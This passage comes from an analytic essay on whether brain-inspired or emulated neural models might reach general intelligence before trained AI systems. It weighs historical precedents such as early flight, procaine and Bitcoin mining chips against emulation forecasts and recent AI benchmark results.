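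The brothers learned most of the rest by testing. Wilbur calculated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years, and wanted to practise by the hour himself. In 1896 Chanute had recommended full-sized gliders as the quickest and cheapest way to learn what flight required. The Wrights' 1900 glider had 165 square feet of wing and no engine, and they flew it mainly as a kite. The control system worked, but the glider needed stronger winds than they had expected. Wright (1901), in *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, reported that they got only about two minutes of practice instead of the hours they had hoped for.

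A bigger glider in 1901 also fell short, producing only a third of the lift Lilienthal's data predicted, according to NASA. The Wrights suspected the Smeaton coefficient, a number in the standard formulas for lift and drag, and concluded that it should be about 0.0033 instead of 0.005. This correction cut the predicted lift by a third, but the prediction was still about twice the real value. To find the remaining error, they had to measure wings directly. Mississippi State University's *Doing It Wright* points out that they couldn't keep building expensive gliders and taking them to the coast, so they built a wind tunnel.

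In late 1901 the Wright brothers made between one and two hundred small wings from sheet steel. After some quick trials, they compared the best designs by changing one feature at a time. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, they recall measuring nearly 50 surfaces at every 2.5 degrees from 0 to 45, about 900 measurements in all. They used the results to design their 1902 glider, which made nearly 1,000 flights in two months. They also used them to design the propellers of the powered machine that flew for 59 seconds in December 1903.

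Cheap testbeds were therefore essential to the invention of the aeroplane, but they were small or engineless versions of the machine the Wrights wanted to build, not copies of birds. The nearest equivalent in AI is testing an idea by training a small network before paying to train a large one. Flight does show that an engineer can keep a bird's curved wing and drop its feathers and flapping. The limits of muscle power and the difficulty of control drove that redesign, and mass production came later.

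### From cocaine to procaine

According to *Anesthetic Agents of Plant Origin*, Albert Niemann isolated cocaine from coca leaves in 1860, after noticing that chewed leaves numb the tongue. In *The Application of Cocaine to the Eye as an Anæsthetic*, Koller reported to Vienna's physicians in October 1884 that cocaine also numbs the eye. He had tried it on animals and people, and eye surgeons soon adopted it. Other surgeons began to inject it near nerves.

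*Lipid Emulsion for Local Anesthetic Systemic Toxicity* describes how addiction and deaths among patients given cocaine led chemists to look for less toxic substitutes. In 1898 Richard Willstätter worked out cocaine's structure. Its core is a double ring of atoms that includes one nitrogen. A link called an ester joins the core to a side group containing a benzene ring (a flat ring of six carbon atoms). Chemists made simpler molecules that resembled parts of cocaine and tested whether they still caused numbness. Beta-eucaine, from the late 1890s, had a single ring in place of the double one. Alfred Einhorn's procaine, which accounts date to 1904 or 1905, had no such core.

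| Part or effect of cocaine | In procaine |
|---|---|
| Benzene ring with an ester link | Kept, with an extra nitrogen group |
| Nitrogen atom that can carry a charge | Kept, on a short flexible chain |
| Double ring at the core | Dropped |
| Second ester group | Dropped |
| Numbing when injected | Kept |
| Numbing when applied to a surface, such as the eye | Mostly lost |
| Narrowing of blood vessels | Lost, so doctors added adrenaline |
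| Euphoria and addiction | Largely lost |

Procaine is simpler than cocaine but not much smaller, with 37 atoms to cocaine's 43. Factories could make it from ordinary industrial chemicals rather than from coca, and the German company Hoechst sold it as Novocain. It was the leading local anaesthetic for about forty years.

Coca supplied cocaine in quantity, so chemists did not have to begin by building a copy. They used the natural molecule as a working example and could test each altered version quickly, because numbness appears within minutes. They redesigned the molecule mainly to make it safer, and the result was also easier to manufacture.

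The development of local anaesthetics is the most encouraging precedent for the staged path. Chemists learned what to keep by altering the original molecule and observing the effect, decades before anyone knew that these drugs work by blocking sodium channels in nerve cells. Developers with a running neural model would be in a similar position, with a structure they could alter and test but no theory of how it works.

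General intelligence would be harder to test for than numbness, which is a single effect that a patient obviously either has or lacks. General intelligence covers many abilities, some of which would appear only after the system had learned for months. Procaine also lost useful effects that the search had not focused on, and doctors could make up for only some of them.

Lignocaine, the best long-term replacement for cocaine, came from a separate line of research. It reached the market in 1948 and gradually displaced procaine, which acts slowly and can cause allergic reactions. Swedish chemists found lignocaine after they tried to make a compound found in barley and got a related one that numbed the tongue. Redman (2011), in *Cocaine*, calls cocaine an ancestor of modern anaesthetics, which is fair as history, but lignocaine did not come from simplifying cocaine.

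### Old programs on new computers

IBM announced System/360 in April 1964 as one family of computers to replace several older lines that couldn't run each other's programs. The new machines couldn't directly run the old programs either, which was a serious problem because businesses had installed thousands of IBM 1401s, small computers from 1959, and had spent years writing programs for them. Honeywell had just announced a rival machine that could run those programs after automatic translation.

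IBM solved the problem with emulators. Most System/360 processors carried out each instruction as a series of smaller steps, stored in a special memory inside the processor. By adding another set of steps, engineers let the same hardware carry out the 1401's instructions one at a time. Software alone could have imitated the 1401, but more slowly, because each 1401 instruction would have taken many System/360 instructions. With the extra steps, a small System/360 could often run an old program faster than the 1401 had.

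This case certainly included a stage of copying, which carried over everything, including the mistakes in customers' programs. But companies used the copy to run payrolls and print invoices, not as a testbed. They later rewrote many of their programs to use the new machines' features, though some kept emulating for years because rewriting was expensive or they had lost the source code.

System/360's architects had decided to break with IBM's older machines, and their design didn't come from studying an emulated 1401. The emulators let customers move to the new machines without losing what they had already paid for. A whole brain emulation of an experienced engineer would be valuable for the same reason, but it wouldn't by itself teach anyone how to build a better mind. IBM's engineers also had manuals that defined every instruction of the 1401, and nobody has anything similar for a brain.

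### One calculation, four kinds of chip

Bitcoin mining is a good example of production pressure without copying. A miner's computer combines a trial number with data about recent transactions and scrambles the result twice with a standard function called SHA-256. If the output is below a target, the miner earns new bitcoins. No one knows how to predict a winning number, so miners try as many as they can, and those who use less electricity per attempt make more money.

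The table gives rounded figures for typical machines, based on the ratings that manufacturers and miners published.

| Hardware and year of use | Attempts per second | Attempts per joule of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop processor (Intel Core i7), 2009 | 20 million | 0.15 million |
| GPU (Radeon HD 5870), 2010 | 400 million | 2 million |
| FPGA (Spartan-6), 2011 | 200 million | 20 million |
| Custom chips (first Avalon miner), 2013 | 66 billion | 100 million |
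| Custom chips (Antminer S9), 2016 | 14 trillion | 10 billion |

The FPGA attempted only half as many numbers per second as the graphics card, but used around a twentieth of the power. Each attempt takes 128 rounds of simple additions and rearrangements of bits. An FPGA can lay out all the rounds like an assembly line, so that it finishes one attempt every clock cycle. Rearranging bits needs no computation on such a chip because it only requires crossing wires. Hardware efficiency rose about 700-fold in the four years to 2013, and another hundredfold by 2016 as manufacturers moved to much finer production processes.

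The original software defined the calculation exactly, so nobody had to discover which behaviour to keep. Every computer in the network still rejects any block that doesn't satisfy that definition. Under the break-even rule, a function that never changes is ideal for custom chips.

Developers of Monero, another digital currency, changed its mining function several times in 2018 and 2019, partly to keep custom chips out. Chips built for the old version could no longer mine the currency, while ordinary processors and graphics cards needed only new software. AI developers also change their designs often, though not to shut out chip makers, so Bitcoin is a better guide to what happens after a design has settled than to how soon it will settle.

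### What a complicated brain is evidence of

Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that brain abilities nobody can reproduce, such as learning from very few examples, are almost no evidence by themselves that advanced AI will take a long time, though people who expect this often cite them. Evolved things tend to be complicated, mysterious and efficient, even when a simple and wasteful design would be good enough for people.

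Probability makes the argument clearer. Let E be the observation that the brain is complicated, and suppose someone has odds in mind that a simple design for intelligence would work:

new odds = old odds × P(E if a simple design works) ÷ P(E if none works)

If brains would look complicated in both cases, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the odds barely change. Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect this. A brain ten times larger might work with a much simpler design, but it would need ten times the energy and make birth harder. A longer childhood would provide more experience but also more chances of being eaten. Natural selection would therefore tend to favour clever mechanisms and built-in instincts, which an engineer with plenty of electricity and data might not need. He adds that much of the complexity may exist to make animals want to reproduce and contribute little to their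 intelligence.

However, if a simple design took little energy for an animal to run, evolution might well have found it, so the brain's complexity is some evidence against designs that are both simple and small. It is little evidence about simple designs that are large and wasteful, the kind Kokotajlo has in mind.

His other, more speculative claim is that size and training time may matter for AI in the way that an engine's power relative to its weight mattered for flight. His research assistant collected data on historical engines and found that their power-to-weight ratio matched that of bird muscle at about the time the Wrights flew. Introducing Wright's 1901 lecture, Chanute said that the lightest steam engines had gone from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10 in fifteen years. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, while engines determined the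 decade in which it was invented. He had guessed that this ratio was the important one before he saw the data, which makes the match more impressive. But he couldn't find figures for many engines, and most of the steam figures included the weight of a whole locomotive.

The Wrights' experience fits this only partly. In his lecture, Wright treated wings and engines as largely solved and balance as the one remaining obstacle. He mentioned an 8,000-pound machine that had lifted itself nearly eight years earlier but failed because nobody could balance and steer it. So almost a decade passed between having enough power to fly and being able to control the flight. That delay is compatible with a claim about decades, but it is long for anyone trying to predict which approach to AI will succeed first.

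Critics in online discussions raised other differences. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-level intelligence evolved only once, so flight may be a much easier problem. One critic applied the same reasoning to nuclear fusion, where knowing the key variables hasn't been enough. Stars show that fusion works, and physicists have long known that temperature, pressure and control of the plasma are the main variables, yet fusion still doesn't supply commercial electricity.

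Others objected that efficiency matters because a machine that uses too much energy can't compete with a human worker. This is true in extreme cases, but electricity is a small part of the cost of computing, so a machine could use far more energy than a brain and still be worth running. Efficiency is therefore more likely to affect how widely people use an AI system than whether anyone can build the first one.

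Kokotajlo calls the flight example weak evidence and accepts that a property of the brain could still be an obstacle. Someone making that case would have to show that AI needs the property and that developers won't find it soon after they have enough computing power. He sketches such an argument about learning from little data but doubts it. Later that year, a program called EfficientZero beat average human scores on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play. The games are a narrow test, but the result supports his caution about declaring a problem decades away.

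Kokotajlo's argument has the same drawback for the staged path as Byrnes's. It makes separability more plausible, but it also makes it more likely that developers can skip the copy.

### Choosing the examples

Selection bias affects every case above. People remember aeroplanes and Novocain because they worked. If engineers try to imitate nature in 100 projects, succeed in ten, and only the successes become famous, someone who later looks for precedents may find ten successes and no failures. Kokotajlo recognised this problem and asked for a broader study of attempts to design things that already exist in nature, to see whether flight was typical.

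Penicillin is a counterexample to procaine. Chemists established its structure in the 1940s, and John Sheehan completed a full synthesis in 1957, but manufacturers still grow mould to make it because that is cheaper than doing the difficult chemistry themselves. They often modify the product afterwards, but they have found nothing better than the mould for making it. If penicillin were the main precedent, we would expect a useful neural model to remain neural.

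Even within flight, the choice of examples can reverse a conclusion. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* compared two animals with nine machines in 2020. The best animal moved 2 to 8 times as much weight over a given distance per unit of energy as the best machine. In 2022, AI Impacts added the Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered aircraft. Its score was about 50 times the albatross's, so engineers appeared to be far ahead.

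That score can't account for all the energy the Zephyr used. It implies that the aircraft moves 111.7 kilograms one metre per joule. Holding up 111.7 kilograms takes about 1,100 newtons of lift, while one joule per metre can overcome only one newton of drag. The Zephyr would therefore need 1,100 times as much lift as drag, and the best gliders manage about 70. AI Impacts notes that its scores leave out energy gained from sunlight, which probably explains the figure. Including this one unusual aircraft, with most of its energy apparently uncounted, changed the winner of the comparison.

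People also draw different lessons from flight. Kokotajlo uses it to argue that AI may not need many of the brain's features. *brains planes blimps and algorithms* uses it to argue that AI is like a brain, since aeroplanes have wings and the Wrights studied birds. Both points are reasonable, because an aeroplane resembles a bird in some ways and not in others. The analogy can't show which of the brain's features AI needs, as aeroplanes need wings, and which it can do without, as aeroplanes do without feathers.

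### Which premises the precedents support

Bitcoin strongly supports the argument from production pressure, but only for a function that has stopped changing. Procaine and the aeroplane show that separability is possible. Convolutional networks are a closer example because they began with a model of the visual cortex. Penicillin shows that separability can't be assumed, even when scientists know a natural product's exact structure.

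The precedents support the claim of cheapness less directly. The Wrights' models and the chemists' trial molecules show how much people can learn from inexpensive experiments, but not that experiments on a copied brain would be inexpensive. None of the cases bears on sufficiency, the claim that a network of point neurons can do useful work, because that depends on facts about neurons, which evidence about wings or anaesthetics can't establish.

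Whether copying should come first depends on the alternatives available at the time. In the 1880s cocaine was the only effective local anaesthetic doctors had, so chemists looking for a safer one had an obvious place to start. Lilienthal had no working aeroplane to improve, and birds were the best example he could study. Anyone who starts copying a brain in 2026 has an alternative, because trained neural networks already do much of what the copy is supposed to make possible.

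## Forecasts of which kind of general intelligence comes first

The strong form of the priority premise requires the staged path to reach general intelligence before anyone completes a whole brain emulation, and also before developers reach it by training systems that draw little on any brain. Writers on emulation have argued mostly about whether the staged path would come before whole brain emulation, which it could well do. It is much less likely to come before trained systems.

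### The coupling argument

People who set out to copy a brain may produce something else on the way. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Emulation research shows how the brain's circuits learn and compute.
2. AI developers can use that knowledge before an emulation is complete.
3. A machine that borrows only some of the brain's methods needs less data and computing than a full copy.
4. Neuromorphic AGI therefore arrives before whole brain emulation.

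Bostrom made the argument well known in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, describes the two technologies as coupled, meaning that trying to build an emulation may lead to neuromorphic AI. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that a crude emulation with a distorted, human-like mind would probably come before a faithful one. He expected the research to lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude emulation. Programmers might need only a few more basic principles of how the brain works, and could ignore most of the biology.

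Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a view close to the staged path in a comment on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* by KatjaGrace (2014). He sees a continuum between copying a brain in detail and borrowing principles from it. As researchers understand more, they can make emulations cheaper to run, reproduce particular human abilities, or pass ideas on to other AI projects. They might do all of this before an emulation is cheap enough to replace a human worker.

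A more recent version of the argument comes from an online debate about whether emulation research does harm. Its author uses "partial brain emulation" for anything that reproduces some of what makes brains powerful, down to an accurate long-running model of a single neuron. Some parts of the brain are much easier to reach, record or understand than others, so researchers will have many partial emulations long before a whole one. The author thinks that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would help AI developers without giving anyone a working emulation. Because the author also believes that advanced AI would most likely wipe out humanity, they conclude that emulation research is harmful unless it succeeds completely. The claim that partial emulations will come first does not depend on that belief about AI.

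Machine learning makes a spill-over more likely. When modellers lack data on part of a brain, they can train the model until it works, as Lappalainen and colleagues did with the fly's visual system. But it is easier to find something that works than to find what the brain actually does. The harm argument includes a hypothetical model that behaves just like a person for thirty seconds and then slowly drifts away, because its learning rules aren't human. A developer on the staged path might be delighted with such a model, even though it would be a failure as a faithful copy.

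So far there is little sign of a spill-over. Blue Brain began in 2005, and no leading AI system is known to use a method from it or from the fly models. This is consistent with the harm argument, whose author thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce useful partial emulations soon and that only a serious emulation project would. That may be right, but the argument is then about a project much larger than any that exists.

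### Scanning without understanding

The main reply to the coupling argument is that researchers might get better at copying brains without getting better at understanding them. KatjaGrace compares emulation to stealing a technology instead of designing it. If an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology locked up nearby, years of getting better at picking locks would yield nothing until one more improvement yielded all of it. Christiano accepts that emulation could arrive this way if imaging and computing became good enough while neuroscience remained poor. He still thinks this is somewhat unlikely, because he expects AI to benefit steadily as people learn more from the brain.

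Byrnes argues that scanning in particular might teach AI developers little, because a wiring map of the cortex mostly records what a brain has learned and contains only indirect evidence about how it learned. Similarly, a language model's parameters contain only indirect evidence about how it was trained. Byrnes expects maps to be much more informative about the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he thinks contain hundreds of specialised circuits. Better scanning would therefore help emulation more than it would help neuromorphic AGI.

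Even so, Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to come first. Nobody can measure and simulate everything that a wiring map leaves out, so researchers have to work out which details matter. He thinks they can't do that without understanding what the circuits are for, and by then they would know enough to build brain-like AGI. If complete human wiring maps already existed by then, he thinks emulation might arrive at almost the same time.

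Several things could still delay emulation by years. The natural way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip may differ from how neurons run them, in which case an emulation would need its memories translated into the new format. Engineers building neuromorphic AGI can also substitute an artificial part for any biological one they don't understand, but someone copying a particular person can't.

The coupling argument is strongest for learning. Shiu and colleagues modelled a fly brain by copying it, with little understanding of how it works. If that approach worked for larger brains, a frozen emulation, which cannot learn, could be built without teaching AI developers much. But nobody has a learning rule that would keep an emulated brain working for months, and anyone who found one could try it in an ordinary neural network the same week. A complete human emulation requires such a rule, so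 AI developers would probably gain the most valuable piece of knowledge before the emulation was finished.

This supports the staged path over whole brain emulation only if a running neural model helps researchers discover the rule. If neuroscientists found the rule through experiments on living tissue and programmers wrote it directly into code, neuromorphic AGI would come first without anyone needing a neural emulation.

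### Eth's case for emulation first

Eth accepts that research towards emulation also brings neuromorphic AGI closer, and agrees with Bostrom that neuromorphic AGI is the most dangerous of the three kinds. It would be messier than de novo AGI, so harder to align with human values, and it wouldn't inherit a person's compassion as an emulation might. Eth still wants whole brain emulation to come first, as long as speeding it up doesn't make neuromorphic AGI more likely to come first instead.

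He expects emulations to be fairly safe at first. Psychologists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people, and brains tolerate small errors. An emulation would also find it harder to improve itself quickly because it inherits the brain's tangled design. Emulations of careful, ethical people could then think faster than the originals and help to build de novo AGI safely. Bostrom is less keen on this order because humanity would face the risks of emulation and later those of de novo AGI, instead of only the latter.

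Most of this is about which order would be best, but Eth also makes a claim about timing. He thinks emulation will probably require nanoscale probes that can record activity inside living synapses, whereas neuromorphic AGI may not. Better probes would speed up both, but emulation more. Suppose that without them, de novo AGI would come first, neuromorphic AGI fifteen years later, and emulation two years after that. If better probes let emulation gain four years on neuromorphic AGI, and neuromorphic AGI gain four years on de novo AGI, emulation would overtake neuromorphic AGI, but de novo AGI would still come first.

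The example also shows the limits of his proposal. If de novo AGI is far ahead, better probes only change which technology comes second.

### Markram's ten years

The best-known forecast of brain simulation was badly wrong. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* describes a 2009 lecture in which Markram promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years. He was then leading Blue Brain, which aimed to simulate a rodent brain. The European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals when it began in 2013 (Schons, 2025, *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*).

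Neither project had simulated a human brain by 2019. Blue Brain's most prominent result, from 2015, was a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons from a tiny piece of rat cortex, less than a millionth of the number in a human brain. Hundreds of neuroscientists objected to the Human Brain Project's direction in 2014, and the project moved towards brain atlases and shared computing tools. It ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain.

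The Fudan researchers' 2024 simulation had as many neurons as a human brain, but it was much simpler and slower. By a generous reading, it fulfilled Markram's promise five years late. Markram would probably not have accepted it, since he sent an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer when Modha announced a simulation of a cat brain in 2009. A date for "simulating a human brain" means little unless the forecaster says how much detail the simulation must have.

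### What AI researchers expected

In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let them choose more than one. Of the respondents who had attended conferences on AGI, 46% chose whole brain emulation, but none of the most-cited AI authors did.

The contrast is large, but only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors replied. If 10% of all such authors had favoured emulation, a sample of 29 would include none who did about one time in twenty. People who attend AGI conferences are also more likely than most to find emulation interesting. The safest conclusion is that emulation had much more support among AGI enthusiasts than among established AI researchers.

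The answers about other approaches are more relevant to the staged path. About four in ten respondents chose algorithms from computational neuroscience, and about as many chose artificial neural networks. These experts thought borrowing from the brain was roughly as promising as training networks, shortly before trained networks became the dominant approach.

### Sandberg's model of emulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, replaced a single guess with 100,000 simulated histories. In each history, emulation arrives when the slowest of three requirements is ready:

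arrival = latest of (hardware, scanning, neuroscience)

For hardware, the program randomly picks a level of detail, centred on detailed electrophysiology, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It finds the year when that budget buys enough computing, using a curve fitted to past prices that eventually levels off. Serious work on scanning begins at a random time within thirty years of 2014 and typically takes about a decade. Neuroscience work starts at the same time, but its duration varies much more. If work began in 2030, and scanning succeeded in 2042, hardware in 2048 and neuroscience in 2055, the emulation would arrive in 2055, when the last of the three was ready.

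In the histories where emulation arrives, the median date is 2064. A quarter of these histories reach emulation by 2053 and three-quarters by 2080, while only 2.4% succeed before 2040. In 20% of all histories, hardware never becomes good enough.

Sandberg says that the predictions mostly reflect his own guesses about each requirement. Some depend heavily on the computing prices used. With an older set of prices, the median moves only five years, to 2059, but the share of histories in which emulation never arrives rises from 20% to 51%. The requirement most often met last also changes, from hardware (56% of cases) to neuroscience (51%).

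The coupling argument is affected by whether hardware or neuroscience is the last obstacle to emulation. If hardware arrives last, researchers will already know how to turn a scan into a working model but lack the computing power to run a whole human brain. They would have good reason to simplify the model, and might get neuromorphic AGI that way. If neuroscience arrives last, the necessary computers will already exist, and emulation could follow a breakthrough quickly. Sandberg also expects less warning in that case, because if hardware were the obstacle, people would first see working emulations of smaller animals.

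Two things have changed since 2014. By the earlier estimate, holding the synapses of a human brain takes about 34,000 H100s, which would cost about $1 billion at roughly $30,000 each. That is the top of Sandberg's budget range, so hardware may already be close to sufficient if a model needs no more detail than this. However, no one has yet begun an industrial effort to scan a human brain. Sandberg's average starting date was 2029, but if the start is equally likely at any time between now and 2044, the average is 2035.

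The model includes no AI other than emulation, so it can't be used on its own to predict which kind of AGI comes first. That requires comparing its dates with forecasts for other kinds.

### Dates for the mouse and the human

Maximilian Schons, who led the work on *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, gives more recent estimates in Asimov Press. He thinks a well-validated emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, could exist in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, at a cost of about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions.

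He calls these figures optimistic. Costs could be ten times higher, the mouse could take ten years longer, and the human could take another 20 to 50 years, possibly until the 2090s. He also expects the first models to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals. AI will speed up some of the work, but he doubts it will speed up the whole process as much, because chemistry and tissue handling take time even with better planning.

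The forecast date for a mouse emulation already looks tight. The McGovern Institute at MIT reports that researchers expect a mouse wiring map to take another 10 to 15 years. A US government programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. A map finished in the late 2030s would leave little time to fit and test a model before the decade ends. Asimov Press estimates that a first human wiring map would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices, more than Schons allows for the entire human emulation. His estimate therefore depends on those prices falling a long way.

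### Trained systems in 2026

Trained systems have improved greatly while emulation researchers have been working on flies. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. The figure was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR puts it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and says its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. No connectome model can attempt any of these tasks, though success on them doesn't make a system generally intelligent.

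ARC-AGI-3 tests the ability to learn something new, which was supposed to be the brain's main advantage, using unfamiliar interactive environments that people can all solve. The best AI score was about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, using the same testing software for every model. A gap of this kind can evidently close within months, which is a reason not to assume that only brains can learn this way.

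Forecasts of AGI still vary by decades, partly because forecasters mean different things by it. At the early end, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect AI that can do all the coding at an AI company around the end of this decade, and broader abilities not long afterwards (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). At the late end, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has a median date of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). But the panel's definition requires AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

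| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures authors | AI that can do all of an AI company's coding | Around the end of this decade |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Schons | Generic emulation of a human brain | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| Sandberg | Human emulation at normal speed | 2064, if ever |

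*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo that estimated the hourly cost of a human emulation, finds essentially no overlap between the dates for emulation and for AGI. It forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. The table separates the dates less clearly, because the panel's 2050 is close to Schons's late 2040s.

That overlap is weak support for emulation, though. It comes from comparing a cautious panel's median with a date that its own author calls optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. A system that falls short of the panel's definition in a few occupations could also still do nearly everything people would want from a generic emulated brain.

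### Emulation after AGI

AGI might build the first human emulation itself, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that this would take roughly a year or more. AGI could make the analysis much faster, but it couldn't make neurons grow faster. The steps mostly have to follow one another:

| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Working out how neurons compute and change | 3 to 12 months |
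| Scanning a mouse brain and testing the emulation | 2 to 4 months |
| Preparing and scanning a human brain | 2 to 4 months |

These add up to between 7 and 20 months. The shortest estimate assumes that everything works almost immediately and that somebody has already paid for thousands of microscopes. Researchers would have to check behaviour that develops over months, and an error found late could force them to return to work on the mouse.

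By the time the emulation was ready, it would be competing with AI that had improved for another year. The memo estimates that an emulation would cost tens to hundreds of times more than a person for the same amount of thinking, and the gap with AI would be even larger. The 20,000 chips in the memo's central estimate could run well over a thousand copies of a leading AI model at once. Even at a tenth of the estimated cost, the emulation would be hard to justify for ordinary work.

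The staged path could avoid some of this expense, because its developers never have to finish a human emulation and could take what they needed from a mouse or a fly. But they would still need a result before trained systems made it unnecessary. According to the memo, AI receives hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while emulation specifically receives an estimated low tens of millions. Spending as much on emulation as on AI would bring emulation dates forward, but the memo describes this as unlikely before AGI.

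### If scaling stops paying

The best case for continuing anyway is that training may run into limits. Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, starts from a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner expected effective computing, which includes the benefit of better algorithms, to grow about 100,000-fold in four years and more than ten-billion-fold over the decade. Growth would then slow sharply, because companies can't keep multiplying their spending once a computing cluster costs $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they can specialise their chips for AI only once.

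Aschenbrenner concluded that AGI will probably arrive this decade or may take a long time. Koene develops the second possibility. He argues that if this decade's largest computing clusters don't produce AGI, building bigger ones is unlikely to be worth the cost, and progress will depend on new ideas that may have to come from studying the human brain. He recommends emulating whole brains because intelligence may depend on how several different algorithms work together, which researchers could miss by studying one region at a time. With an emulation, researchers could also follow a single thought through a circuit from start to finish, and so test explanations that ordinary recordings leave unresolved.

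Carboncopies, which published the argument, is a nonprofit dedicated to whole brain emulation, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The argument is still a sensible one for a hedge. Its weak point is the step from needing new ideas to needing ideas from the brain. AI companies employ thousands of people to look for better algorithms, and most of them don't study neurons. The hedge succeeds only if training stalls short of AGI, the missing idea is in the brain, and studying a running model of the brain reveals it before ordinary neuroscience or AI research does. If each condition has an even chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is one in eight. That can justify a modest investment, but not a prediction that the staged path will come first.

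As of late 2026, training shows no clear sign of stalling. But Aschenbrenner's period of rapid growth runs into the early 2030s, so it may take several years to learn whether the condition for Koene's argument holds.

A long plateau in the progress of trained systems would revive interest in the staged path, especially if they kept failing at something that animals do easily and more computing didn't help. Even better evidence would be a learning rule that needed less data, found by changing a running fly or fish model and shown to improve an ordinary network of the same size. A mouse emulation that worked soon after its wiring map was finished would also be encouraging, because it would show that developers can copy a brain before they understand it, and would give them a mammalian brain to experiment on.

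### Brain data in trained systems

The history of deep learning modestly supports the weaker form of priority, that neural models contribute to whichever route reaches general intelligence first. An appendix to the memo, written largely by Claude, sorts twenty major advances in deep learning by how much they owe to neuroscience. It finds a strong influence in only two, the original idea of a neural network and convolutional networks, both from before 1990. It finds a weak connection in five others, including reinforcement learning from prediction errors, and none in the remaining thirteen, including transformers, the design behind today's language models.

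The memo estimates that neuroscience now contributes about 3% of progress in AI, and gives zero as the most likely figure. That could understate the value of a rare breakthrough. If each decade had a 20% chance of a discovery that saved five years, the expected gain would be one year per decade, or 10%. The memo calls this generous. The classification is also open to argument, because a principle can influence researchers without being cited.

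More direct evidence comes from image recognition. In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues placed a fixed model of the primary visual cortex in front of ordinary image networks. They based its filters on recordings from primates and added random noise like that of real neurons. The combined networks were better at recognising images altered to fool them. A running neural model, though a very simple one, therefore improved a trained system, as the weaker premise requires. But part of the benefit came from the noise, which engineers can add without modelling a cortex.

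The reservoir experiments with the fly's wiring provide similar evidence. Both results concern narrow tasks, and neither method seems to have become standard in leading AI systems. Brain data can therefore improve a trained network, but nobody has shown that it brings general intelligence closer.
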